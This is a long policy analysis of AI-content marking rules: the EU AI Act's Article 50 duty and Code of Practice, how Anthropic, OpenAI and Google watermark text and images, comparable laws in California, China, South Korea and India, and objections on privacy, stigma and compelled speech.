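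The large AI companies in that section include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Black Forest Labs also signed, which could matter for the many apps that use its models. Adobe, Amazon, Apple, ElevenLabs, Midjourney, Runway, Stability AI and xAI were not on the list.

The number of signatories is a poor measure of how much AI content carries a mark. Companies that sell marking or detection tools can sign the providers' section without running a generator. Lufthansa and Barcelona's provincial council have also signed it, and neither is likely to produce as much AI content as a popular chatbot. Signatories have only committed to the Code's measures, and the Commission's list does not show which of them have implemented those measures.

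A company that hasn't signed the Code may still mark its output. Of the eight companies in the 2025 study that ran their own models and marked their images, only Google and OpenAI have signed. The other six, including Adobe and Midjourney, can try to show that they comply with the EU duty without the Code.

Outside Hugging Face, Rijsbosch and colleagues found no mark in 23 systems, and none of the providers they named for those systems appeared on the Commission's list of signatories in November 2026. The systems whose providers did sign, ChatGPT, Gemini, Bing Image Creator and Mistral's Le Chat, had all marked their images in 2025. For image generators, the Code has mainly attracted companies that had already started marking. Some providers of the 23 unmarked systems may have since added marks without signing, or stopped serving the EU, but the list provides no evidence that the law has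 changed what they do.

### Text watermarks since August 2026

The change is much easier to see in text. Before the duty applied, Google was the only one of the three best-known chatbot companies to watermark its text. By early December 2026, all three had introduced text watermarking or begun rolling it out.

Anthropic first watermarked models launched from 2 August, then added watermarks to older ones. By early December, it listed text watermarks for 19 Claude models, including Opus 3 from 2024. The watermarks also apply when customers use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services.

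Six of the older models may not mark their text reliably if developers change settings such as temperature from their defaults. Temperature controls how often a model chooses less likely words. Most people who use Claude's own apps never see these settings, but a company that builds a product on one of the six models might change them for ordinary reasons and lose the watermark without noticing.

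OpenAI took longer and did less. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published on 5 October, it called text watermarking an early technology with "significant limitations" and said it would introduce its own watermark, textGrain, in phases. Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* that eligible EU users, with or without a paid subscription, would start to receive marked text over the following weeks. That schedule used the transition period for older systems, which ended on 2 December.

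Businesses that use OpenAI's models through its API, which lets other software use them, can choose whether to turn the watermark on. This could repeat the problem that Rijsbosch and colleagues found with images. If a company builds a homework app on OpenAI's API and forgets to turn on the watermark, the app's text will have no mark from OpenAI, whereas a current Claude model would mark the text automatically.

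OpenAI's figures suggest that textGrain works fairly well on unedited text. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the detector finds about 80% of marked 200-token passages at a target false-positive rate of 1%, but only 17% after someone changes a quarter of the words. The 80% rate is twice what Nemecek and colleagues measured for SynthID-Text at the same length, but they used different models and a simple detector, so the comparison doesn't show which watermark is better.

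Few people can check text for a watermark, although text is the medium in which the duty has changed providers' behaviour most. OpenAI gives approved researchers and expert organisations access to its text detector case by case, partly because it worries about false positives and missed watermarks. Anthropic's text detector is in a private preview for groups such as regulators, fact-checkers and educational organisations. By contrast, anyone can check files for Claude's C2PA records, and OpenAI has public tools for recognising its images and audio.

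### Images and audio

Large providers had less to change. InfoQ (2026) reported in August that they had converged on C2PA records for images, audio and video. In May 2026, three months before the duty applied, OpenAI also began adding Google's SynthID watermark to its images, so their provenance no longer depended on metadata alone.

Two competitors also share a watermarking technology, SynthID. This might eventually make checking easier, because a fact-checker with a suspicious picture has fewer kinds of watermark to look for when large companies use the same one.

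### Marking outside the EU

In response to the EU law, Anthropic applies Claude's watermark worldwide, so a user in Brazil also gets marked text. OpenAI decided not to make watermarking a global default, so a ChatGPT user in Paris may receive marked text while one in New York doesn't.

Anthropic is still looking for a durable way to limit its watermark by region, so it may not keep applying the watermark worldwide. OpenAI's rollout suggests that a company can restrict a text watermark to one region, at least in its own apps. Restricting it is harder when a business in one country builds a product for customers in another, which may be why OpenAI offers the watermark to API customers everywhere.

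CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, pointed out that a similar California law took effect on the same day as the EU duty and might also have influenced Anthropic. That law covers images, video and audio, so it may help explain how companies mark those. It is an unlikely reason for Claude's text watermark because it does not cover text.

### How much the law changed

The best evidence that the duty changed what providers did is OpenAI's text watermark. The company began to mark ChatGPT's text three years after it had a working method, and by default only in the EU. If better technology or public demand had been the main reason, OpenAI would have had little reason to limit the default to the EU. Anthropic's decision to add a watermark to a 2024 model is also hard to explain without a law that covers older systems.

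Google is the main counterexample, since it began watermarking Gemini's text in 2024. But EU lawmakers had agreed on the AI Act by then, and companies knew that a marking duty was likely. Some of the 19 systems with marks in the 2025 study of image generators may have added them to prepare for August 2026, in which case a simple comparison of before and after would understate the law's effect.

A simple before-and-after comparison could also overstate the law's effect, because marking was already spreading for other reasons. C2PA had more than 6,000 members and affiliates by early 2026. OpenAI might have added SynthID to its images without any law, because it already knew its metadata was easy to remove. For large companies' images, the duty probably did more to improve marks than to introduce them.

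The law had the most potential to change the 31 image generators in which Rijsbosch and colleagues found no mark. They published their testing tool, so other researchers can rerun the same prompts to see how many of those systems now mark their images. A second test would need access to more detectors than the first, or it would count systems with new, secret watermarks as unmarked. It would also need to include apps that have appeared since 2025, because a provider that wants to avoid the duty can close one app and open another under a new name.

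## What a mandate requires in the EU and elsewhere

Article 50(2) of the AI Act has three sentences. The first requires providers to mark their systems' output and make it detectable, the second sets four tests of quality, and the third lists exceptions. The developer of a small image app could not tell from these sentences whether a watermark is enough or signed metadata is also needed. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain in more detail who has to mark what, and the EU Code describes how. Neither is legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but companies and national authorities have little other guidance.

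### Who has to mark what

The duty covers any company that offers a generative AI system in the EU, wherever it is based and whether or not it charges. It also covers a company that offers its system only outside the EU if people in the EU use the output. But the European Commission does not think incidental or unforeseeable use should be enough. A Japanese company with an image generator for the Japanese market would not have to comply just because someone reposted one of its pictures in Spain.

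Open-source developers get no general exemption. If they release a complete system that generates images, the system has to mark them. Article 50 does not require marking from a developer that publishes only a component, such as a model without an app around it, though the Commission encourages model developers to build marking in. A person who then runs the model at home for private purposes has no duty to label the images, so it is quite possible that nobody has to mark or label them.

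The Act covers images, audio, video and text, including content that is partly human-made. The guidelines exclude some output that nobody is likely to mistake for human work or that no human is meant to read:

- very short output, such as single words and image captions
- source code, along with the comments in it
- messages that one machine sends to another
- an AI agent's intermediate reasoning
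- unfinished material inside a film, game or advertising workflow, although the company has to mark the final version.

Excluding source code makes the duty much easier to meet. In the tests described earlier, detection of SynthID-Text watermarks in code was little better than chance, so a provider could hardly have promised to mark code reliably.

Article 50(2) also has three exceptions. Providers need not mark the results of standard editing, output that does not substantially change the user's input, or output from systems authorised by law to detect or prosecute crime. The first two exceptions depend on how much the AI changed, and the Commission gives many examples.

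| Medium | No mark needed | Mark needed |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Correcting grammar, translating | Summarising, or rewriting that changes the style, structure and meaning |
| Images | Minor cropping, blurring a face, colouring a black-and-white photograph | Replacing a face, or removing an object in a way that changes the meaning |
| Sound | Reducing noise, transcribing a conversation | Imitating a specific person's voice |

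According to the law firm Reed Smith, the final guidelines expanded the list of exclusions, which now explicitly includes source code and translations. A press release translated by Claude may therefore carry a watermark that, on the Commission's reading, the law does not require. Perhaps Anthropic goes beyond the requirement because marking all text is simpler than deciding for each answer whether Claude is translating or writing.

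Some business software is also exempt from the duty, but only if its output is purely technical, such as an engineering design, and only a limited group of professionals at the provider and its customer may see it. The company must also have safeguards that keep the output from leaking.

### One app and the model behind it

Suppose a three-person company in Ghent sells an app that adds furniture to photographs of empty flats. An estate agent uploads a picture of a bare living room, the app sends it to a large developer's image model, and the model returns the same room with a sofa in it.

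The Ghent company is the provider because it offers the system under its own name. The large developer is a provider only of the apps it offers itself. If a picture from the Ghent app has no mark, the authorities will therefore go to the three-person Ghent company, although perhaps only the developer has the expertise to build a watermark.

The company does not have to build one, though. The European Commission allows it to rely on marks that the model developer or a specialist vendor adds, as long as it can show that they meet the legal standard. If the app removes the signed metadata when it shrinks a picture for the agent to download, the company has to put a valid record back. It also has to make sure that people who may see the picture can use a working detector, which may be the developer's. If the company runs an open-weight model on its own servers, there may be no developer's mark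 to rely on, in which case it has to add its own or buy a marking service.

Model developers can make this easier by signing the Code themselves, which lets them document that their marks meet the requirements. Black Forest Labs' signature could therefore let many small companies reuse its test results instead of running their own, although those companies would still be responsible if the marks turned out to be inadequate.

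Whether a picture of a flat needs a mark depends on what the app did to it. Brightening a dim room is standard editing. Adding a sofa probably isn't, and removing a damp stain from the ceiling certainly isn't, because the picture no longer shows the flat as it is.

The estate agent is the deployer and has to add a visible label if the picture is a deepfake. According to Reed Smith, an advert that shows a real product against an AI-generated background is not a deepfake, but one that makes the product look better than it is counts as one. The picture of the flat without its damp stain would therefore seem to be a deepfake. The property website that carries the advert has no duty under the Act. If the agent leaves off the label, a buyer will learn about the editing only by running a detector or visiting the flat.

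### The four tests

Marks and detectors have to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable. The guidelines define each term.

- A solution is effective if it lets people find out that content came from the provider's system.
- It is reliable if it correctly tells marked content from other content under normal conditions, across everything that the system can produce.
- It is robust if it still does so after common changes and deliberate attacks.
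- It is interoperable if people can detect AI content across different providers' systems, whichever marking technique each provider chose.

Providers can combine several techniques, and the requirements apply to the combination as a whole. Signed metadata is not very robust, for example, but adding a watermark can make up for that.

The Act sets no numerical threshold for any of the tests, such as the share of marked content a detector must find or how many false positives it may produce. Providers must meet the tests "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account the type of content, the cost and the accepted state of the art.

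The European Commission reads "technically feasible" as an objective standard that depends on what available technology can do, whatever a particular company's resources. A three-person company therefore cannot argue that watermarking is infeasible if it could buy it from a vendor. Cost is a separate consideration, so the company can still argue that a method is too expensive for the small benefit it would bring. The state of the art means methods that the field accepts as good practice, so providers do not have to adopt experimental research. They must keep up as the state of the art changes.

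Whether OpenAI's text watermark complies depends on the feasibility qualifier. Its detector misses most passages once someone has changed a quarter of the words, though the Code lists word substitution and paraphrasing among the ordinary changes that marks should withstand. OpenAI still complies if no text watermark on the market does better without spoiling the text. If a rival's stronger method became accepted practice, the same watermark could stop complying.

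Article 50(5) says that people must receive the information, at the latest, when they are first exposed to the content. Someone who scrolls past a picture can't see a hidden mark, so the Commission had to stretch this wording. Its guidelines treat "first exposure" as the moment when somebody decides to check the content and opens the detector. This makes hidden marks lawful, but a provider can then comply in full while almost everyone who sees a fake, like the millions who saw Weber's picture of Maduro, learns nothing from the mark.

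### What the Code adds

The Code, which the European Commission published in June 2026, sets out methods for meeting the four tests. It uses "will" for measures that signatories must take and "encouraged" or "may" for optional ones.

Signatories must put both signed metadata and an invisible watermark in images, audio, video, and text in files such as PDFs or Word documents. The drafters say they require both because no single technique can yet pass all four tests. They will allow a single technique in future if a provider can prove that it performs at least as well, and they already allow one for products whose output stays inside the product, such as a car's navigation system. Signatories may also log everything the system generates, but the log cannot replace the marks.

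Free-form text, such as a chatbot's answer that someone copies into an email, cannot carry metadata, so a watermark alone is enough. Signatories have to watermark passages of more than 200 tokens, or about 150 English words. The drafters knew that detection would be less reliable at this length than for very long text. In tests by Nemecek and colleagues, SynthID-Text's detector missed most marked passages of that length. The threshold therefore requires a mark even on fairly short answers, but a teacher or journalist who checks one may well get no result.

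Each signatory must also offer a free detector. A signatory with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use if the detector is expensive to run, but it may never charge public authorities, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, schools or civil society groups. Signatories must delete uploaded content as soon as the check is complete. On request, they must supply a digitally signed copy of the result, which would allow a newspaper to prove later what the detector had reported.

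Signatories to the Code can restrict detectors for free-form text to verified experts with a legitimate need, including media and educational organisations, because the results may mislead people. OpenAI and Anthropic both do this. The restriction is supposed to end when better detectors become available, but the Code gives no date.

A further problem is that somebody with a suspicious picture does not know whose detector to try. By 2 February 2027, signatories have to adopt at least one way to make their watermark detectors work together. They can choose from the following:

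1. A common access method, so that one checking tool can send the picture to many providers' detectors and read the answers.
2. A public signpost in the content, which anyone's software can read and which names the right detector.
3. A shared detector that several providers run together and that any other signatory can join.
4. Another solution that works about as well.

The signpost would save the most effort, since a fact-checker would need only one detector instead of dozens. But a mark that everyone can read may be easier to find and remove, and if it were removed, the fact-checker would have to try the detectors one by one. A common access method avoids this weakness but sends every suspicious picture to several companies.

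Signatories have to test their marks before they release a system and regularly afterwards. The tests have to include content of different lengths and types, as well as likely attacks. No official benchmarks exist yet, so signatories can use their own, and market surveillance authorities can review the results. Without common benchmarks, however, authorities will find it hard to tell which watermark is better, because a company that scores 90% may have used a much easier test than one that scores 70%.

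Under the Code, if a user uploads a picture with signed metadata, the signatory's system should preserve that metadata where it can. Signatories must also forbid users to remove metadata marks deliberately, with exceptions for purposes such as research. For open-source systems, a warning in the documentation is enough.

### How a voluntary code works under a binding duty

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the Act, invited experts to start drafting the Code in autumn 2025. The drafting involved more than 187 participants from industry, universities and other groups. According to Reed Smith, the Commission found on 8 July 2026 that the Code was adequate for putting Article 50 into practice, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, agreed the next day.

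The finding that the Code was adequate meant that authorities should concentrate on whether companies that sign it keep their commitments. It also removed the immediate prospect of compulsory common rules, which the Commission could have written for every provider if the Code had been inadequate. Companies that helped draft the Code therefore had good reason to agree on something workable.

Signing the Code does not prove that a company complies with the law, and authorities can still investigate signatories, as Reed Smith points out. A signatory that breaks the law may get a smaller fine because it followed the Code. If a signatory opts out of part of the Code, it loses this advantage for that part.

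A company that does not sign the Code has to show by other means that it meets the four tests. The European Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares what the company does with the measures in the Code. If the Ghent company used a watermark but no metadata, it would have to explain why the watermark is enough on its own. Robustness might be easy to show, but interoperability would be harder, because signed metadata is the only kind of marking with an established common standard.

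The Code is therefore the benchmark even for companies that rejected it. They have to justify each departure from it, and authorities may want access to their systems to test the marks. Large companies can manage this; Adobe, for example, has not signed, but it helped found C2PA and should have little trouble explaining its metadata. For a small company with no compliance staff, copying the Code is likely to be cheaper than arguing for an alternative.

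This still differs from a technical regulation, because a provider with a better method can use it without waiting for lawmakers to change the law. The AI Office will also review the Code at least every two years. But this freedom means that no company can be sure its marks are good enough until an authority or a court has looked at them.

### Where legal wording and technology part ways

Lawmakers elsewhere have often not addressed the questions that the guidelines and the Code are meant to answer. Fábrega and colleagues compared the AI Act with the 42 American bills in their collection and described each of the 43 documents using six parameters. Many documents contained more than one kind of provision, so some of the counts overlap.

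| Parameter | What the 43 documents contained |
|---|---|
| What counts as AI content | 17 covered any use of AI, 23 only some uses, and 3 gave no definition |
| Where the rule applies | 20 applied generally and 23 only to particular uses, most often election advertising |
| Who must do what | 26 made users disclose, 14 made providers add marks, 10 called for standards, and 7 banned removal |
| Which techniques are acceptable | 38 described them broadly and 5 named a specific type |
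| What the disclosure must be like | 26 set general qualities, 25 set specific requirements, and 7 set none |
| What happens to violators | 13 set financial penalties, 8 relied on existing statutes, and 22 mentioned no penalty |

A provider duty like the EU's was fairly unusual. Of the seven documents that became law, only the AI Act and California's S 942 contain one.

Some bills were unclear about what they required. Five used the word "watermark" without defining it. A Pennsylvania bill defined it as a mark on an AI-generated image or video, but required it to cover 30% of the content with at least 50% opacity, so the sponsors presumably meant a visible mark. A bill in Congress prescribed the wording of a disclaimer but not its placement.

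The more serious gaps arise where a rule is clear but technically impossible to satisfy. Every bill that placed the watermarking duty on providers applied it to all of a model's output. But some output is too short to carry a watermark. If a user asks a chatbot for a single vowel, for example, it has only five possible answers. Under a literal reading, providers would violate such a law every day. The EU has largely solved this problem by excluding very short output.

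Of the 14 bills that required a hidden mark, only two, both from California, mentioned any process for detecting it. Under the others, a company could in principle comply with a mark that nobody could detect. On detection, the AI Act requires only that output be "detectable", but the European Commission treats this as a duty separate from marking and says that marking without a means of detection does not comply.

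Ten documents mentioned robustness, usually in general terms, and none set a limit on false positives. An Illinois bill called for disclosures that were permanent or hard to remove. Fábrega and colleagues object that a mark can survive cropping but not compression, or the reverse, so the law doesn't help a developer choose between two such marks. Six documents called for as much robustness as is technically feasible. The most robust visible watermark covers the whole picture, so this requirement, taken literally, would put robustness above everything else.

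The AI Act uses a similar phrase, but its effect is milder because providers have to balance four tests and can consider cost. The Code also lists the changes that a mark should survive, such as screenshots, cropping, printing and scanning, but leaves open how well it should survive them.

Rules on what a mark must contain can also conflict with the technology. Several bills required details such as the tool's name and the time of creation, but a text watermark can typically hold only a few bits, far too few for a date. California's S 942 calls for such details but avoids this limit because it requires hidden marks only in images, audio and video. Rules on content can also raise privacy problems, and the guidelines say that marking should not involve information about the person who made the content. The EU requires only that a mark show that content is AI-generated, though the Code encourages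 providers to add the system's name and the time.

Seven bills prohibited people from removing marks, and only one, from Ohio, required intent to conceal that AI had made the content. Ordinary image compression can destroy a watermark, so someone might break the law under the other six by emailing a photograph. Researchers who attack watermarks to find weaknesses would also risk breaking it. The Code's ban on deliberate removal is narrower because it covers only metadata, exempts research and works through the provider's terms of use.

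### California, China, South Korea and India

California has changed its law twice since SB 942 passed in 2024. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) postponed the law's start to 2 August 2026 and added duties for large platforms, sites that host AI systems and camera makers. SB 1000 became law and took effect on 30 September 2026. Until then, the law covered only systems with more than a million monthly users. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that SB 1000 removed this threshold, narrowed an exemption for media and entertainment, and rewrote the duties on detection, provenance data and licensees.

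The change affects companies outside California. If the three people in Ghent let the public in California use their app, they came under Californian law that day, however few customers they had there.

The table compares the EU and California with three Asian countries whose rules began to apply between September 2025 and February 2026.

| | Who must mark | Kind of mark | Must the provider offer a detector? | Platforms | Start |
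|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Providers of generative AI systems | Hidden; deployers label deepfakes and some text | Yes | No duty in the AI Act | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for older systems |
| California | Providers of generative AI systems open to the public there | Hidden, in images, audio and video | Yes | Large ones must look for standard provenance data and show it from 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
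| China | Online services that generate content for the public | Hidden record in the file; visible label where people could be misled | No | Must check files and label posts | 1 September 2025 |
| South Korea | Businesses that offer generative AI | Visible or machine-readable; clear notice for realistic fakes | No | No duty in the AI Basic Act | 22 January 2026 |
| India | Online services with tools that make synthetic audio, images or video | Visible or audible label, plus permanent metadata where feasible | No | Large social media platforms must ask users, check and label | 20 February 2026 |

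China's labelling measures require much more of platforms than EU law does. A platform must check each file's metadata for a record of AI generation and tell viewers if it finds one. If there is no record but the user says AI made the content, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated. If there is no record and the user says nothing, but the platform's own tools find signs of AI, it labels the file as suspected AI-generated content.

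China's requirement that platforms look for marks would have helped with the Maduro picture, because people would not have needed to suspect it first. But the hidden mark China requires is a metadata record, which is the easiest kind of mark to lose, and the measures only encourage watermarks. If someone had posted a screenshot, the record would have been lost and the platform would have had to rely on its own detector, and such tools make errors. The EU Code asks for a sturdier mark, but the AI Act does not require anyone in the EU to look for it.

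India also combines duties on AI tools and on platforms. The government's draft of October 2025 would have required a visible label to cover at least 10% of an image, much like the Pennsylvania bill. The final rules dropped the percentage and require a prominent label. They cover sound and pictures but not plain text, so a chatbot's essay that would need a mark in the EU needs none in India.

South Korea's AI Basic Act has lighter requirements. A business can usually choose a machine-readable mark if it also tells the user at least once that AI made the output. Realistic fakes need a notice that people can clearly recognise. The government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year, so companies' early behaviour will be weak evidence of how they respond to a threat of punishment.

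A provider that operates in all five places cannot use one mark everywhere. Two layers that satisfy the EU Code would cover much of what the others require of hidden marks, but China and India also require labels that people can see or hear. An Indian label with metadata would not satisfy the Code, which also requires an invisible watermark and a detector.

In the United States, the federal government may yet limit what states can require. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered too burdensome, including any that force AI companies to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A company could try to argue that a compulsory mark does this. In 2024, Louisiana's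 governor cited the First Amendment when he vetoed a bill on election deepfakes.

But an executive order cannot repeal a state law. That would take a court ruling or an act of Congress. California extended its law to small providers nine months after the order, which suggests that the order did not deter it. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes a growing tension in American AI governance while Governor Gavin Newsom was considering that session's bills. For now, a provider that serves Californians must pay for marks and detectors that a federal judge or Congress could later make optional.

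## Objections to a mandate and the replies

Critics of mandates doubt that the law will ever catch anyone who means to deceive. They also argue that provenance records can expose people who need to stay anonymous, that marks stigmatise honest writers, that governments are not allowed to force companies to speak, and that small firms will struggle with the cost of marks and a detector. Most of these objections are much stronger against some kinds of marking than others, so a narrower duty might avoid them.

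### Deception with unmarked tools

FIRE, an American free speech group, fears in *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems* that a mandate would help deceivers. It predicts that they will use tools from other states or countries, and that people will trust their fakes more because a picture without the required disclosure will seem real. It also objects that honest users would have to attach a notice that makes their work look deceptive.

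The technical part of this argument is hard to dispute. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, no known technique guarantees that a watermark survives once another developer adapts an open-weight model. Researchers have built watermarks into the parameters of open text models so that deleting a line of code can't remove them, but further training still may. Even a closed model can lose its watermark if the company lets customers train it on their own examples.

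A deceiver can also misuse a system that follows the law. To discredit a real photograph of a police beating, they could ask a compliant image editor to replace part of the background. The new file would carry a genuine mark, and a platform that labelled it only "AI-generated" would cast doubt on the whole scene. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, calls this a "reversal" attack and recommends that checking tools show which parts of the picture were edited. Signed metadata can record this if it stays with the file.

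How much the coverage gap matters depends on which tools people use to make harmful content, and the evidence differs by type of harm. For sexual deepfakes, open-weight models are a large part of the problem. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford counted almost 35,000 downloadable model variants for depicting particular people. These were versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux, the image models from Stability AI and Black Forest Labs. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022, and 96% of the variants targeted women.

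Large hosted services can also cause this kind of harm. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days around New Year 2026. Watermarks would have done little to help the victims, because many users requested the images publicly on X, where anyone could see that Grok had made them.

The case for a mandate is stronger for political deception. Ian Weber made his picture of Maduro with Google's tool, although free generators that didn't watermark their output were easy to find. Even state-backed groups use hosted services. In October 2024 OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 20 deceptive operations that had tried to use its models that year, some of them linked to states. But OpenAI can see only its own users, so its count doesn't show how many propagandists were running open-weight models instead.

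A marking rule can do little about a person who runs an adapted open-weight model on a computer at home, but it can reach websites that offer the same model to visitors. A website that does so under its own name is a provider under the AI Act, and many of the generators in which Rijsbosch and colleagues found no mark were apps or online demos. If those sites had to mark their images, a casual deceiver would need to install a model instead of opening another web page. A determined deceiver would do that, but nobody has measured how many casual ones would give up.

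### Marks that name a system and records that name a person

The human rights group WITNESS describes a documentary filmmaker whose editing software attaches C2PA records to her files. By default, the software adds the name and email address she entered during installation to every file she exports, and the setting that stops this is in an advanced menu she has never opened. She later films a confrontation between managers and workers and tries to send the clip anonymously to a press freedom organisation abroad, but the file contains her name.

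Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) warns that identity requirements could easily follow once marking is compulsory. Without any change to the C2PA standard, a government could require journalists to register with a national authority before their work can carry verified records. People involved with the standard have known about this danger for years. WITNESS's *Harms Modelling in the C2PA* listed possible abuses, including laws that force journalists to identify themselves.

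The filmmaker did not use generative AI, so Article 50(2) would not have required a mark on her clip. Her name came from an optional identity extension to C2PA. A compulsory AI mark can reveal much less, depending on what it contains.

| What the mark contains | What someone with a detector learns | What the provider could learn from its records |
|---|---|---|
| The system only | Which system made the content | Nothing more, unless it has logged the content |
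| The system and the time | The system and when it made the content | Perhaps the account, by checking who was using the system then |
| A code for each account | A code that means nothing by itself | The account |
| A signed record with a name | The name | The name |

Even the time recorded in a watermark can identify someone. Suppose a small service makes 500 pictures a day, at random times, and its marks record the minute. About 70% of the pictures would be the only one made in their minute, so anyone with the service's log could match each of them to a single account. If the marks recorded only the date, each picture would share its date with 499 others. The EU Code encourages providers to record the time, and a provider that does so could protect its users by recording only the date.

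*Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) proposes embedding user-identifying information in generated content so that investigators can trace a harmful image to the person who made it. This would be useful against blackmail and sexual deepfakes, but a government could also use it to trace a dissident who made a satirical picture of the president. A blackmailer could avoid the mark by running an open-weight model at home.

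Signed records can authenticate content without naming its author. Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, discusses approaches ranging from pseudonyms to full anonymity. In one example, a photographer documenting human rights abuses wants to show a link to a news agency, and the agency wants to be unable to identify the photographer even if a court orders it to. Cryptographic tools for such cases include ring signatures, which prove that one member of a group signed something without revealing which one. These tools would not have protected the filmmaker, because she did not know there was anything to hide. She needed software that left her name out unless she chose to add it.

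WITNESS does not oppose provenance systems. At the July 2026 launch of its report on these risks (described in *Trustworthy by Design*), Jacobo Castellanos of WITNESS called provenance "a key tool for reclaiming trust" and asked for safeguards against surveillance. The report also warns that checking a file can leave a record of who checked it. The EU Code requires signatories to delete the uploaded content, but that does not by itself delete that record.

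Privacy is a strong objection to requiring marks that identify a person, but a weak one if the mark names only the AI system. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines already discourage putting personal information in marks, and a law could remove most of the remaining risk by forbidding such information in compulsory marks.

### An essay that a person wrote and an AI polished

One student spends a week researching and writing an essay in her third language, then asks a chatbot to make the English sound natural, and it rephrases nearly every sentence. Another student asks a chatbot for a complete essay and changes a third of the words himself. A watermark detector would probably find stronger evidence of AI in the first essay, because the chatbot chose a larger share of its final words.

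In Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026), Mike Masnick argues that a watermark reduces every use of AI to "a simple binary". He has little sympathy for people who want to cheat, but he worries about people who use AI reasonably, including non-native English speakers and some disabled people, when many others are hostile to any use of it. He would prefer a scale, and points to a website that rates AI involvement from one to five.

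Many people could be in the first student's position. Anda Bologa, a researcher at the think tank CEPA, cites a British Council estimate implying that only about one in five English speakers is a native speaker. She also cites a Carnegie Mellon study of graduate students in which AI cut average writing time by 65% and improved the quality of the writing, with larger gains for those using English as a second language. Second-language speakers would therefore lose the most if employers or teachers treated this kind of help as cheating.

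Better detectors could solve only part of the problem. *Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts* (2025) estimates how much of a mixed text is watermarked, and *Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts* (2026) describes a method for locating the watermarked parts. These methods would help a writer who pasted one AI paragraph into a long article of her own. For the first student, they would correctly show that nearly the whole essay was watermarked, but not who did the thinking.

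*Beyond the Final Actor* (2026) comes closer to what a teacher wants to know, because it distinguishes human writing polished by AI from AI writing edited by a person. It looks for signs of both the original creator and the later editor. But a detector of this type has to infer a text's history from its style, so it can be wrong about people who write unusually.

Defenders of watermarks have a good reply, because detectors that rely on style have a poor record with non-native writers. Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven of them in 2023 on 91 English essays by non-native speakers and found that they wrongly flagged an average of 61%. A watermark detector does not judge style, so writing plain English without AI should not make someone more likely to be flagged. This makes watermarks much safer for non-native students than the style-based detectors some schools already use.

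The consequences for students who use AI depend largely on how their school responds when a watermark is detected. Universities can't ignore AI use, since CEPA cites research at the University of Reading in which 94% of fully AI-written exam answers went undetected. A teacher could treat a flag as a reason to ask for drafts or discuss the essay. But the AI Act does not stop an employer from rejecting a report because of a watermark, and the worker may never learn why.

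EU law partly avoids this problem because the Commission's guidelines do not require a mark for grammar correction or translation. A provider could therefore turn off the watermark when someone asks only for proofreading. But the first student asked for more than proofreading, and that request might count as either correcting or rewriting.

Masnick also thinks the deepfake threat has largely failed to materialise, which would weaken the case for marking anything. FIRE says AI-generated media has not materially affected any US election. But a fake can do serious harm without changing an election result, as sexual deepfakes do. Bologa shares Masnick's worry about text but sees good reasons to mark fake recordings, cloned voices and fabricated photographs, because people may believe the events in them happened. The stigma objection is therefore a serious argument against a duty to mark text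 but a much weaker one against marking realistic audio and pictures.

### Compelled speech in the United States

The First Amendment limits the US government's power to compel speech as well as its power to restrict it. FIRE argues that the protection against compelled speech covers even metadata. It testified against a Washington state bill, HB 1170, that would have required hidden disclosures in AI-generated images, video and audio. It argued that the bill burdened a wide range of speech without addressing any specific problem.

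A court's answer would depend heavily on which test it applied. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three:

- **Strict scrutiny** is the default for laws that dictate what someone must say. The government has to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass.
- **Intermediate scrutiny**, also known as the *Central Hudson* test, applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and must not go further than necessary.
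- **The *Zauderer* test** is the most lenient. It allows compelled commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial", reasonably related to a substantial government interest and not unduly burdensome.

Courts used to apply *Zauderer* to most factual disclosures by businesses. This became less certain in 2018, when the Supreme Court struck down a California law requiring notices at crisis pregnancy centres because abortion was a controversial topic. Since then, courts have also blocked warnings about possible cancer risks from acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the danger. The comparison with food labels offers a mandate only limited protection. In 2026 a federal court blocked a Texas food warning about ingredients that foreign authorities supposedly disapprove of. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reports that the court found *Zauderer* inapplicable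 because the law was controversial.

None of the following rulings concerned a hidden AI mark, but together they suggest how a court might treat one.

| Case | What the law required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *X Corp. v. Bonta*, 2024 | Social media companies had to report on how they handle topics such as hate speech and misinformation | Blocked under strict scrutiny |
| *Babylon Bee v. Lopez*, January 2026 | People who spread deceptive election media in Hawaii needed a visible or audible disclaimer to avoid liability | Struck down under strict scrutiny |
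| *X.AI v. Bonta*, March 2026 | AI developers had to publish a summary of their training data | Not blocked, under intermediate scrutiny |
| *X Corp. v. James*, 2026 | Social media companies had to disclose their content policies to New York | Upheld as a rule on commercial speech |
| *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, November 2026 | Large companies had to report greenhouse gas emissions and climate risks | Reports on a company's own emissions and purchased energy allowed; the rest found likely unconstitutional |

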